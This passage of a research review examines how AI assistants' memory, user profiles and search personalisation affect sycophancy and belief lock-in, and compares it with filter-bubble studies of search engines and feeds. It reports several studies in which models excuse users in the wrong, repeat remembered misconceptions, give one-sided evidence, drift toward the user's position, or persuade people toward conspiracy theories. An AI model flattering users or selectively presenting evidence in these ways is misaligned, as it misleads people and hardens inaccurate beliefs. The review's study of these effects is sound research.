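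This is compatible with Hagar's findings, because the source categories don't separate outlets by political slant. If a conservative profile led a model to replace a progressive newspaper with a conservative one, both would count as news media and the result would look unchanged. The questions also gave the assistants little reason to tailor sources to the user, since a party's own website is an obvious source for its position. The profiles described users' politics and knowledge but not their favourite publications, which had the strongest effect in Hagar's audit. Mochizuki and Noguchi do show that giving these assistants a user's politics did not shift them towards a different type of source, such as blogs instead of newspapers, even though the profile could also affect their live search queries.

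### Memory and agreement

An assistant can also cite the same sources but draw a different conclusion from them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight US students used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual assistant for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either the full transcript or a short memory profile based on it, and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

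The conflicts came from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged each poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters about 81 per cent of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full transcript | Change with memory profile |
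|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a summary of the user raised agreement far more than the conversations it came from. One possible reason is that the summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect matters more than the information itself. Two other results support this explanation. How well a model understood a user's personality did not predict how much it agreed with her, and for some models even unrelated conversations with no personal details raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout.

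An assistant can receive a user's history without becoming more agreeable, as GPT 5.1 did, although it still excused the user in 41 per cent of cases. Llama 4 Scout's result is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the model may have been poor at building useful profiles, and they had to discard 38 per cent of its transcript contexts because it produced gibberish.

The same students also rated how closely short explanations of US policy, written with and without their transcripts, matched their own political views. A transcript made no difference on average, but it did when the model could infer the user's politics. Answers from models with a very accurate picture of the user scored between a quarter and half a point higher, on a four-point scale, than answers from models with none. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what people want. CJR quotes OpenAI's chief executive,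 Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should start from the middle but that if a user wants it to be conservative, "it should reflect you".

### Losing the correction

Personal advice seldom has a right answer, so it is a poor guide to what happens with factual questions. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used factual questions in *Recalling Too Well*. They wrote simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, passed them through three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep), and later asked a model the question that the user had wrong. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any context but then answered with the user's mistake.

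| GPT-5.2 given | Science and medicine | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0's memories | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS's memories | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep's memories | 3.7% | 18.1% |

People strongly agree on the answers to the moral questions, so a rate of 41 per cent is a serious failure. The relative increase was also large for science and medicine, but the model still made the user's mistake less than 4 per cent of the time. The rate for contested questions, such as the one about seed oils, is probably somewhere in between, because some answers are better than others but few settle the matter.

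Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the step that turns a conversation into short notes, which tends to keep what the user said and leave out the assistant's reply. If Ines says that seed oils inflame the arteries and the assistant answers that trials have not found this, the note may contain only her claim. When the researchers made the simulated assistant push back against the misconception, Mem0's error rate on moral questions fell only from 44 to 42 per cent, while Zep's fell from 25 to 16. When the user then accepted the correction in her own words, Mem0's rate dropped to 7 per cent. Ines tends to carry on as before, which is therefore the behaviour most likely to leave her original opinion in the notes.

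Accurate memories improved answers by the same mechanism. When the stored belief was correct, models that had first got a moral question wrong switched to the right answer 72 to 87 per cent of the time. Memory therefore makes the later answer depend on whether the user was right to begin with. There is a similar dependence in Batista and Griffiths's derivation, where the assistant samples from whatever world the user has in mind.

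*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for this failure, describes it as relying on old memories when the task needs factual evidence or newer information. *PersistBench* (2026), another such test, adds that a remembered claim to expertise can also have this effect, not only a remembered belief. If Ines had once mentioned she trained as a nurse, a model might defer to her about arteries.

### A label or an opinion

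Memories can record a user's opinions or only what kind of person she is. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items on US policy, each with evidence for both the left-wing and the right-wing position, and asked 13 models to comment on them. Each prompt described the user as one of nine American political types, stated an opinion in the first person, did both, or did neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

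Labels and stated opinions both shifted the answers, but mostly in different models. Each model's gap is the difference between its average shift towards the right and its average shift towards the left. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for labels but −5.2 for opinions, meaning it moved slightly away from the opinions users stated. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 4.6 for labels but 10.3 for opinions. Across all 13 models, those that ranked higher on the label gap tended to rank lower on the opinion gap (a correlation of −0.76), so a test that uses only stated opinions could pass a model that readily stereotypes its users.

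A label and an opinion together moved answers by less than the sum of their separate effects, and usually by about as much as the larger effect alone. When the two conflicted, answers sometimes moved in the direction of the label. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right when told that the user was a committed conservative, even though she had just argued for the left-wing position.

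The scoring models also flagged answers that gave one side's facts and left out the other's, which this report calls selective evidence. They flagged 9 per cent of answers when the model had no information about the user, 20 per cent with a label, 28 per cent with an opinion and 39 per cent with both. The news item contained all the facts for both sides, so the one-sidedness came entirely from writing the answer, which happens after any retrieval.

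These shifts look far larger than those in Hagar's audit, but the instructions differed. Fu and colleagues told the models to give an opinion and said the analysis was for a user with the background described, which invites tailoring. Hagar asked factual questions and left the model to decide whether the memory mattered. The scores are also rough, with a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers that had both a label and an opinion.

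### Where the agreement comes from

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy at three stages of an assistant's development and use. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Their automated grader matched the majority of human raters on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

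One common explanation is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer to hear that they are right. The researchers checked this in three public collections of such ratings. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly negative in another, so the preference depends heavily on whom the developers ask and how.

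Developers also train models on ratings from other models, which follow written criteria. In an experiment with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers had an AI system write criteria for 20 attractive-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained on these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained on the opposite values. The difference was consistent across all 20 pairs of values, but the researchers had picked values likely to show it.

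Personalisation had the largest measured effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to get the model to agree with a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made almost no difference, so the effect came from the match between the profile and the message. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the combined increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

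The wording of the message made a bigger difference than the profile. When given no personal information, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages that showed little openness to disagreement and 14 per cent of those that showed a lot. At least with these models, a user who wants a straight answer may therefore gain more from showing openness to disagreement than from deleting their profile.

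### Real accounts

Nearly all of these results come from memories or profiles that researchers created themselves, because companies don't let outsiders control the memory in their products. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), however, used ChatGPT's own memory in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, when ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o. They set up one account for a user with typically Republican views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and another for a user with typically Democratic views on them. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican account mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while answers to the Democratic account mentioned democracy and global matters more often.

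The study used only eight questions and a mostly qualitative comparison, so it gives no useful estimate of the effect's size. It does show how erratic real memory can be. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers stated the opinions ten times, so they had to discuss them with it at length. It stored a view on abortion after eight messages, then one on gun control after a single sentence. For the Republican account, it stored nothing after eleven messages about gun rights. A real profile is likely to be longer and messier than Hagar's single sentences, and could have a stronger or weaker effect.

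None of these studies measured whether an answer changed anybody's mind. The nearest evidence comes from Jain and colleagues' study, in which students compared political explanations written with and without their own history, though a user outside an experiment sees only one version. In 48 per cent of pairs, the students said one explanation matched their views more closely than the other.

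## Do one-sided answers make people more certain?

In short experiments, people become more certain of their view when an assistant gives them only support for it. Ordinary assistants, without instructions to take the user's side, have less consistent effects. In the broadest test so far, they brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

People discussing these studies often confuse confidence, extremity and accuracy. Confidence is how sure someone is of her position, extremity is how far that position is from the middle of the scale, and accuracy is how close it is to the truth. Ines might go from 80 to 95 per cent sure that seed oils do slight harm, which would make her more confident but no more extreme. Or she might come to think they do enormous harm without feeling any surer, which would make her position more extreme. To tell whether either change brought her closer to the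 truth, researchers would need a question with a known answer.

### The rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths used a number puzzle to test their prediction that examples chosen to fit a person's guess make that person more certain of it but no closer to the truth. They recruited 557 people online, showed them the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants wrote down a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an assistant built on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

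In the classic version of this puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people propose sequences themselves and often test only those that fit their guess. Here the assistant chose the sequences, so the differences between groups come from its choices.

A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two, which is too narrow. The table shows what four of the five versions of the assistant might offer someone who guessed this, and how each group did.

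| How the assistant chose sequences | Example | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | Any three even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 2-8-14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8-10-12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| By default, with no instructions on choosing | Up to the model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

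In the fifth version, the assistant had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to pick. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths had instructed the confirming assistant to use only sequences that obeyed the real rule. It therefore misled people with true examples, as the factual sycophant does in the simulations. The default assistant had much the same effect, although nobody had asked it to confirm anything. The two were equivalent in a statistical test, but the test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default group's rate. The evidence for a gap between the default assistant and random examples is much stronger.

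The experiment does not establish that contradicting people helps them find the truth more often than agreeing with them, because the difference between 14.1 and 8.4 per cent was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). However, the two groups' confidence ended up 30 points apart. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. The assistant's choice of examples therefore changed how sure these people were without helping them find the rule.

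Contradicting examples may have helped so little because they, too, were chosen in response to the participant's guess. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps", so a participant could swap one narrow guess for another. A random list of even numbers would probably soon rule out both.

Random examples made people more accurate but much less confident. If the 29.5 per cent who found the rule had stayed as confident as they were at the start, everyone else's confidence would have had to fall by about 81 points on a 100-point scale to explain the overall drop. So some people who found the rule probably doubted it.

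More people also dropped out of the random group. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1 per cent of the random group and 1.8 per cent of the confirming group, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to leave. This could exaggerate the results but is unlikely to explain them. If everyone with a missing rating had stayed as confident as before, confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points on average. If a similar share had dropped out before the last guess and all of them had failed, the random group's discovery rate would be about 25 per cent, still more than four times the default group's.

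Few people care about a rule for even numbers, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. Batista and Griffiths are unsure whether the effect would be weaker or stronger for political and social beliefs.

### Facts and flattery

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans chatted with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control. The researchers told the model to validate the first group's views and challenge the second's, and gave it no instructions for the third. A control group discussed owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their opinion on gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation.

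*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating assistant raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The challenging one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation on a subject most Americans have heard argued many times. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

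An assistant that takes the user's side usually praises her view and also supplies facts that support it. The first two experiments could not show which of these matters, so the third tested them separately on 1,183 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that the agreeing and disagreeing assistants each came in two versions, one that gave facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed. For example, one agreeing assistant might give a supporter of gun control figures on firearm deaths, while the other might tell her only that her concern was thoughtful and well founded. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini so that the result would not depend on one company's model.

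People who had talked to the agreeing assistant ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeing one, but only when the assistants gave facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided presentation of facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This is the most direct evidence that selective evidence, rather than warmth, hardens opinions. Removing every compliment from an assistant might make it less pleasant to use without reducing the harm. A search assistant with a neutral tone could still harden opinions if all its sources supported the user's view.

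People were also poor at noticing slant in assistants that agreed with them. They rated the sycophantic assistants as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both to take a side. Users of the agreeing search assistant in Sharma and colleagues' study also missed its slant.

The third experiment is weaker evidence of how much the agreeing facts did on their own, because its main comparison is between agreeing and disagreeing assistants. In the first experiment, the gap in extremity between those two was about five points. Slightly more than half of that gap came from the agreeing assistant making people more extreme, and the rest came from the disagreeing one making people more moderate. The gap in the third experiment may divide similarly. With 200 to 300 people in each group, the third experiment could also have missed a small effect of validation.

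*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) suggests that flattery may have a small effect after all. The experiment separately varied the slant of the search information and the tone of the assistant on the subject of ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller but significant one. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either. The slant was random, regardless of what participants thought, so the experiment shows that one-sided facts can persuade people about an unfamiliar policy, but not that they entrench opinions people already hold.

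None of these political experiments can measure accuracy, since there is no correct level of support for gun control. As with the caffeine searches, part of the shift may be reasonable, because people may have learned something new.

### Assistants that nobody told to agree

Most of these studies compare assistants that were given special instructions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people discussed real conflicts from their own lives with an assistant. The study found that a sycophantic assistant left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than one the researchers had set up not to be sycophantic. According to Iyer, the sycophantic assistant's answers were less likely to mention the other person or that person's perspective, so here too the assistant left out one side.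 This comparison leaves open whether people would have been better off with no assistant.

In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-4o did not make attitudes on gun control significantly more extreme, although they had predicted it would. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the default assistant behaved much like the confirming one. The tasks may explain the difference. A model has to invent a sequence for the puzzle, and one that fits the user's guess is an obvious choice. On gun control, its training data includes many summaries of both sides.

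*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant across 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting share prices, sharing money with a stranger and supporting public policies. Each of the 1,500 participants faced ten of these. They first read about the decision and said which way they were leaning. Then they chatted with an ordinary assistant, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

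The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, making 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, or about 62 in every 100. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. The gap between them was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than without a chat. It narrowed at least marginally in ten of the 30 tasks and widened in one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3 per cent of whom had predicted that the assistant would instead push people further apart.

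On tasks with a correct answer, the assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people became more confident that they had chosen well. Confidence rose along with accuracy here, whereas in the number puzzle it rose in the group that did worst. A rise in confidence is therefore evidence of harm only if something else shows that people learned nothing.

The more sycophantic assistant weakened the convergence, so slant did affect people. But even that assistant did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat.

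Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect assistants to flatter them, so they discount what they hear. If so, ordinary users are closer to the informed user in the simulations than to the naive one. Consistent with this, the slant had a larger effect when it exceeded what people were used to, and people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. A simpler explanation, compatible with theirs, is that users may have converged because they heard new opposing arguments. About 38% of arguments still went against the user's leaning, and some must have been new to her. Convergence was larger when the assistant voiced a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts. Time spent chatting made no difference, so extra time to reflect was probably not the cause.

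This study is good evidence against the idea that slanting answers towards a user's view always makes her more extreme. It is weaker evidence about Ines. Participants had only just formed their leanings, about a task that was new to them, whereas she has held her view for weeks and changed her cooking because of it. The answer she got in week three also contained two sources for the harm, one mixed source and none against, so she had much less than 38 per cent opposing material to learn from.

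Commercial assistants may be about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent its 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and found about the same average level of sycophancy and no upward trend over time. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that people consistently preferred sycophantic assistants, but they compared these with an assistant that challenged its users. People may like some agreement but not want more and more of it.

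### When the assistant starts on the other side

Even an assistant that begins by disagreeing with a user may not continue to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues measured opinion change in both the person and the model. They assigned each of 266 Americans one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o began by arguing against the participant's view. One group debated with a standard version for at least ten minutes, and another with a personalised version that was given their background, personality and stated opinions. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

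The researchers scored both sides on a five-point scale. To score the model, they gave it the finished conversation and asked it to rate its own agreement with the topic statement.

| | Control (83 people) | Standard chatbot (84) | Personalised chatbot (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the person's opinion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the model's position | None | 1.19 | 1.48 |
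| Distance between them, before → after | – | 3.46 → 1.71 | 3.54 → 1.65 |

Debating with a chatbot changed people's opinions no more than reading a statement did, as neither difference from the control group was significant. The model's position shifted much more. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together mainly because the model's position moved, and in 36 mainly because the person's did. The model usually moved towards neutral instead of switching sides.

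A classifier labelled each message by the kind of persuasion it used. The model shifted after about 40 per cent of messages, whether the person had reasoned step by step, appealed to emotion or told a personal story. The labels are imperfect, scoring 73 per cent in a human check, but they give no sign that the model shifted more often when given better reasons.

Jiang and colleagues say that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people's and the model's opinions, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two chatbots is 0.06 on a five-point scale for people and 0.29 for the model. Judging from the published averages and spreads, the model's difference falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance. The opinion scores also ignore direction, so a person who moved towards the model's view counts the same as one who moved away from it.

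The model's shift towards the user's view may matter more for lock-in than the small changes in people's opinions. After arguing with an assistant for ten minutes, a user can hold the same belief while the assistant has become less critical of it, so any contrary evidence comes mostly at the start. Users may not notice this shift. Participants greatly underestimated how far the model had moved towards them, and they rated the personalised and standard versions as about equally sycophantic.

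### Facts chosen against the belief

One-sided facts can also loosen a belief that looks locked in. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to each person's reasons, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average among those who heard the counterarguments. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

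In later work, the same researchers varied how the model argued. The effect largely disappeared only when they stopped the model from using factual evidence. Similarly, in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the gap between agreeing and disagreeing assistants disappeared without facts. Both results depended on the facts the assistant presented, and the difference lay in which side it chose them to support.

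The conspiracy dialogues were also personalised and one-sided, since the model had instructions to argue for a single conclusion and tailored its case to each person. But it used information about each person to find evidence they were missing, whereas a sycophantic assistant uses such information to find evidence they will like. The model also had plenty of accurate material to work with, because its conclusion was true, or at least much better supported than the conspiracy theory.

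In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting the theories. Requiring accuracy therefore protects people when nearly all the evidence is on one side, but it would protect Ines less, because real studies reporting harm from seed oils are easy to find.

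Contrary evidence does not persuade everyone equally. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than the two other types tested. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that moderate people were easier to convince and that people with extreme views may hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees. That second finding comes from reading the conversations and is a hypothesis for others to test. The conspiracy dialogues count against it as a general rule, since their participants held views that most people would call extreme.

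Good counter-evidence can also leave people less certain without persuading them of the opposite. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested ways of helping people in India, Singapore and the United States tell true claims from false ones. A chatbot improved their judgement very slightly (by 0.097 standard deviations), while links and a static version had no significant effect. All three made people less willing to share false claims, by almost the same amount. In one comparison, chatbot users also became less certain, and the paper's tentative interpretation is that this was a reasonable response to counter-evidence. The drop in certainty was one significant result among many null ones, but such a drop could be an improvement, as it probably was for most people who saw random sequences in the number puzzle.

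### How long the effects were followed

Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed up with participants after ten days and two months, and belief in the conspiracy theories was still about as low as it was right after the conversation. The experiments in which assistants supported people's views had no comparable follow-up. Batista and Griffiths last measured confidence in the third round of the puzzle. Rathje and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues compared opinions before and after one brief conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded each decision soon after the chat about it.

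Experiments that end with the conversation cannot show whether a four-point rise in certainty would fade by the next morning or lead someone to ask a more one-sided question the next day. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week experiment on how sycophantic assistants change the way people approach their closest relationships, but it does not track whether people grow surer of a disputed claim.

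## Do people see a narrower range of information outside the laboratory?

Outside the laboratory, search engines and social media feeds have mostly narrowed the information people see less than Pariser feared, and often less than people's own choices have. Most of this evidence predates assistants with memory. Newer studies of AI search seem to contradict one another. One found that AI answers spread people's reading over more topics, while another found that language models offer a narrower range of claims than a web search does.

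The studies also differ in whether they measured exposure, which is what a system shows someone, or attitude, which is a person's position on an issue or feelings about a group. Lock-in involves certainty as well as exposure, but hardly any field studies have measured certainty.

### What Google showed different people

In one of Pariser's examples, from the Egyptian revolution of 2011, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got travel agencies. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 audit, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) studied how common such differences were. Results can also differ for reasons unrelated to the user, because search companies constantly update their indexes, run data centres that are slightly out of sync and test changes on random users. The researchers allowed for this noise when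 they compared the results of 200 Google users and 100 Bing users.

Personalisation changed 11.7 per cent of Google's results and 15.8 per cent of Bing's, or one or two links on a page of ten. It changed lower results more than top ones, and was highest for politics, news and local businesses. The researchers looked for the cause by running 120 queries from accounts that each differed in one respect. Only the user's location and whether she was logged in had a measurable effect, even though the researchers had also built up histories of searches, clicks and browsing for the accounts.

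A person's previous search also affected the results of her next one. When Hannák and colleagues searched for "hawaii" and then, from Boston, for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the shop in Hawaii. They treated this effect as noise and excluded it from their audit. But chat assistants carry context over by design, because they use the conversation to write their queries, so the audit left out an influence that matters much more in chat than it did in search.

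*Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (Robertson, Lazer and Wilson, 2018) used real people's accounts. In the weeks after Donald Trump's 2017 inauguration, 187 people installed a browser extension that ran each search simultaneously in an ordinary window and a private window without their cookies. The searches were names and phrases such as "Donald Trump" and "Republican", plus Google's suggested completions. Differences between the two sets of results were relatively small. They were 19.3 per cent larger for people who were logged in, but did not vary significantly with the person's party.

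Another paper from the project, *Auditing partisan audience bias within Google search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), reports "little evidence" of a filter bubble, but found that results near the bottom of the page came from more left-leaning sources than those near the top. Everyone who types the same query gets this slant, so it can skew the evidence people see even without a filter bubble.

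All these audits measured exposure, and researchers chose the queries, so the audits could not capture any slant in people's own wording. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; final version in *Nature*, 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues studied people's ordinary use of Google. They used a browser extension to save the results that appeared on the screens of 276 volunteers around the 2018 US elections and 459 in 2020. They also recorded which results these volunteers opened and which other sites they visited.

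Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats shared the site on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap in these scores between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites that people | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

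On this scale, the 2020 browsing gap is about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, while the gap in Google's results is close to that between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The small differences in exposure largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's age, other characteristics and search terms. Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online* quotes Robertson: "Google doesn’t do that much personalization in general".

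Scores for whole sites are crude, because one newspaper can publish articles on both sides of a question. The averages also hide a few heavy users. In 2020, about 7 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of the unreliable news that people opened from Google. If belief lock-in is similarly concentrated, a study could find almost no effect on the average user and miss a serious problem.

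These results count in favour of Google's old ranking, but they are less reassuring about assistants. On a results page, users chose which links to open, whereas an assistant makes much of that choice for them. If its developer personalises it using people's clicks, it will learn from the behaviour recorded in the second and third rows of the table, where the partisan gap is larger. Hagar's audit showed that when a model remembers a user's favourite publisher, this can change which articles it cites.

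The evidence is also getting old. Hannák and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for long, because search companies keep changing their methods. Google has since connected AI Mode to people's email and begun to apply their choice of favourite sites across its products.

### Feeds and recommended videos

A social media feed has more room than search results to follow a user's tastes, because it doesn't have to answer a question. Around the 2020 US election, university researchers working with Meta changed users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months and measured both what those users saw and their attitudes.

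Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the median Facebook user ordinarily got about half of her content from friends, pages and groups on her own political side, and about 15 per cent from the other side. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for some of them. This had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitude measures, which included ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

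For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. This considerably changed what people saw, with more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. They also spent less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

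The result could mean that feeds never had much influence or that most of their influence came earlier, so it doesn't show that one-sided feeds are harmless. The participants were adults in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, with years of political experience and many other sources of news. Cutting back like-minded content tests whether existing beliefs weaken, and beliefs that were already locked in would be expected not to change.

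In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's attitudes. Across four experiments, nearly 9,000 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that looked like YouTube. The researchers altered YouTube's own recommendations to be either balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy attitudes. However, the exposure was short, and the researchers acknowledge that experiments of this kind cannot detect very small effects. The rise in extremity that Rathje and colleagues found after a chat with an agreeable assistant was under three percentage points, so these experiments might have missed an effect of that size.

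Two experiments on the social network X did find changes in attitude. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents, or antidemocratic attitudes, up or down in 1,256 people's feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025) reports that people's feelings about the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The scale measures warmth towards people, not beliefs about disputed facts.

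The other experiment found an effect closer to lock-in. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but users who switched away from it did not move back. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after the ranking stopped. However, the direction of the shift was the same whatever the user's own politics, so the study is better evidence of a shared shift than of personal bubbles.

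None of these feed experiments reports certainty as a main outcome, so they could have missed people growing surer of views they already held.

### AI answers at the Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest field test of AI search, which *The Washington Post* ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024, just before it launched a search tool called Ask The Post AI. The experiment covered 37,561 readers who searched the site. All of them got a list of articles, and 10,922 also got an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles.

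The researchers sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics. They called the 14 topics that reached the most readers "shared" and counted how much each person consumed on these and on the rest. One opened article counted as one unit, as did one displayed answer. To measure breadth they used the effective number of topics,

effective number = exp(−sum over all topics of *p* × ln *p*)

where *p* is a topic's share of what someone consumed. A person who divides her reading equally among four topics scores 4. If one topic takes 70 per cent of her reading and the other three take 10 per cent each, she scores about 2.6.

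| Average per reader | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units on shared topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units on other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Effective number of topics | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Share spent on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Effective number, opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |
| Share on the ten most popular, opened articles only | 40.7% | 38.1% |

The last four rows cover readers with at least two units. Readers with AI answers consumed 69 per cent more on shared topics, but their total consumption rose by 82 per cent. Shared topics therefore fell from about 50 to 46 per cent of the total, as attention moved towards less popular topics.

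The 82 per cent figure counts each answer as equal to an article. Judging from the published totals, the average answer had fewer than a hundred words and the average article about 1,200. Measured in words, consumption rose by only 14 per cent. The records show only what appeared on the screen, so readers may have skipped some of the answers. When Lee and colleagues counted an answer as half an article, the increases shrank but remained.

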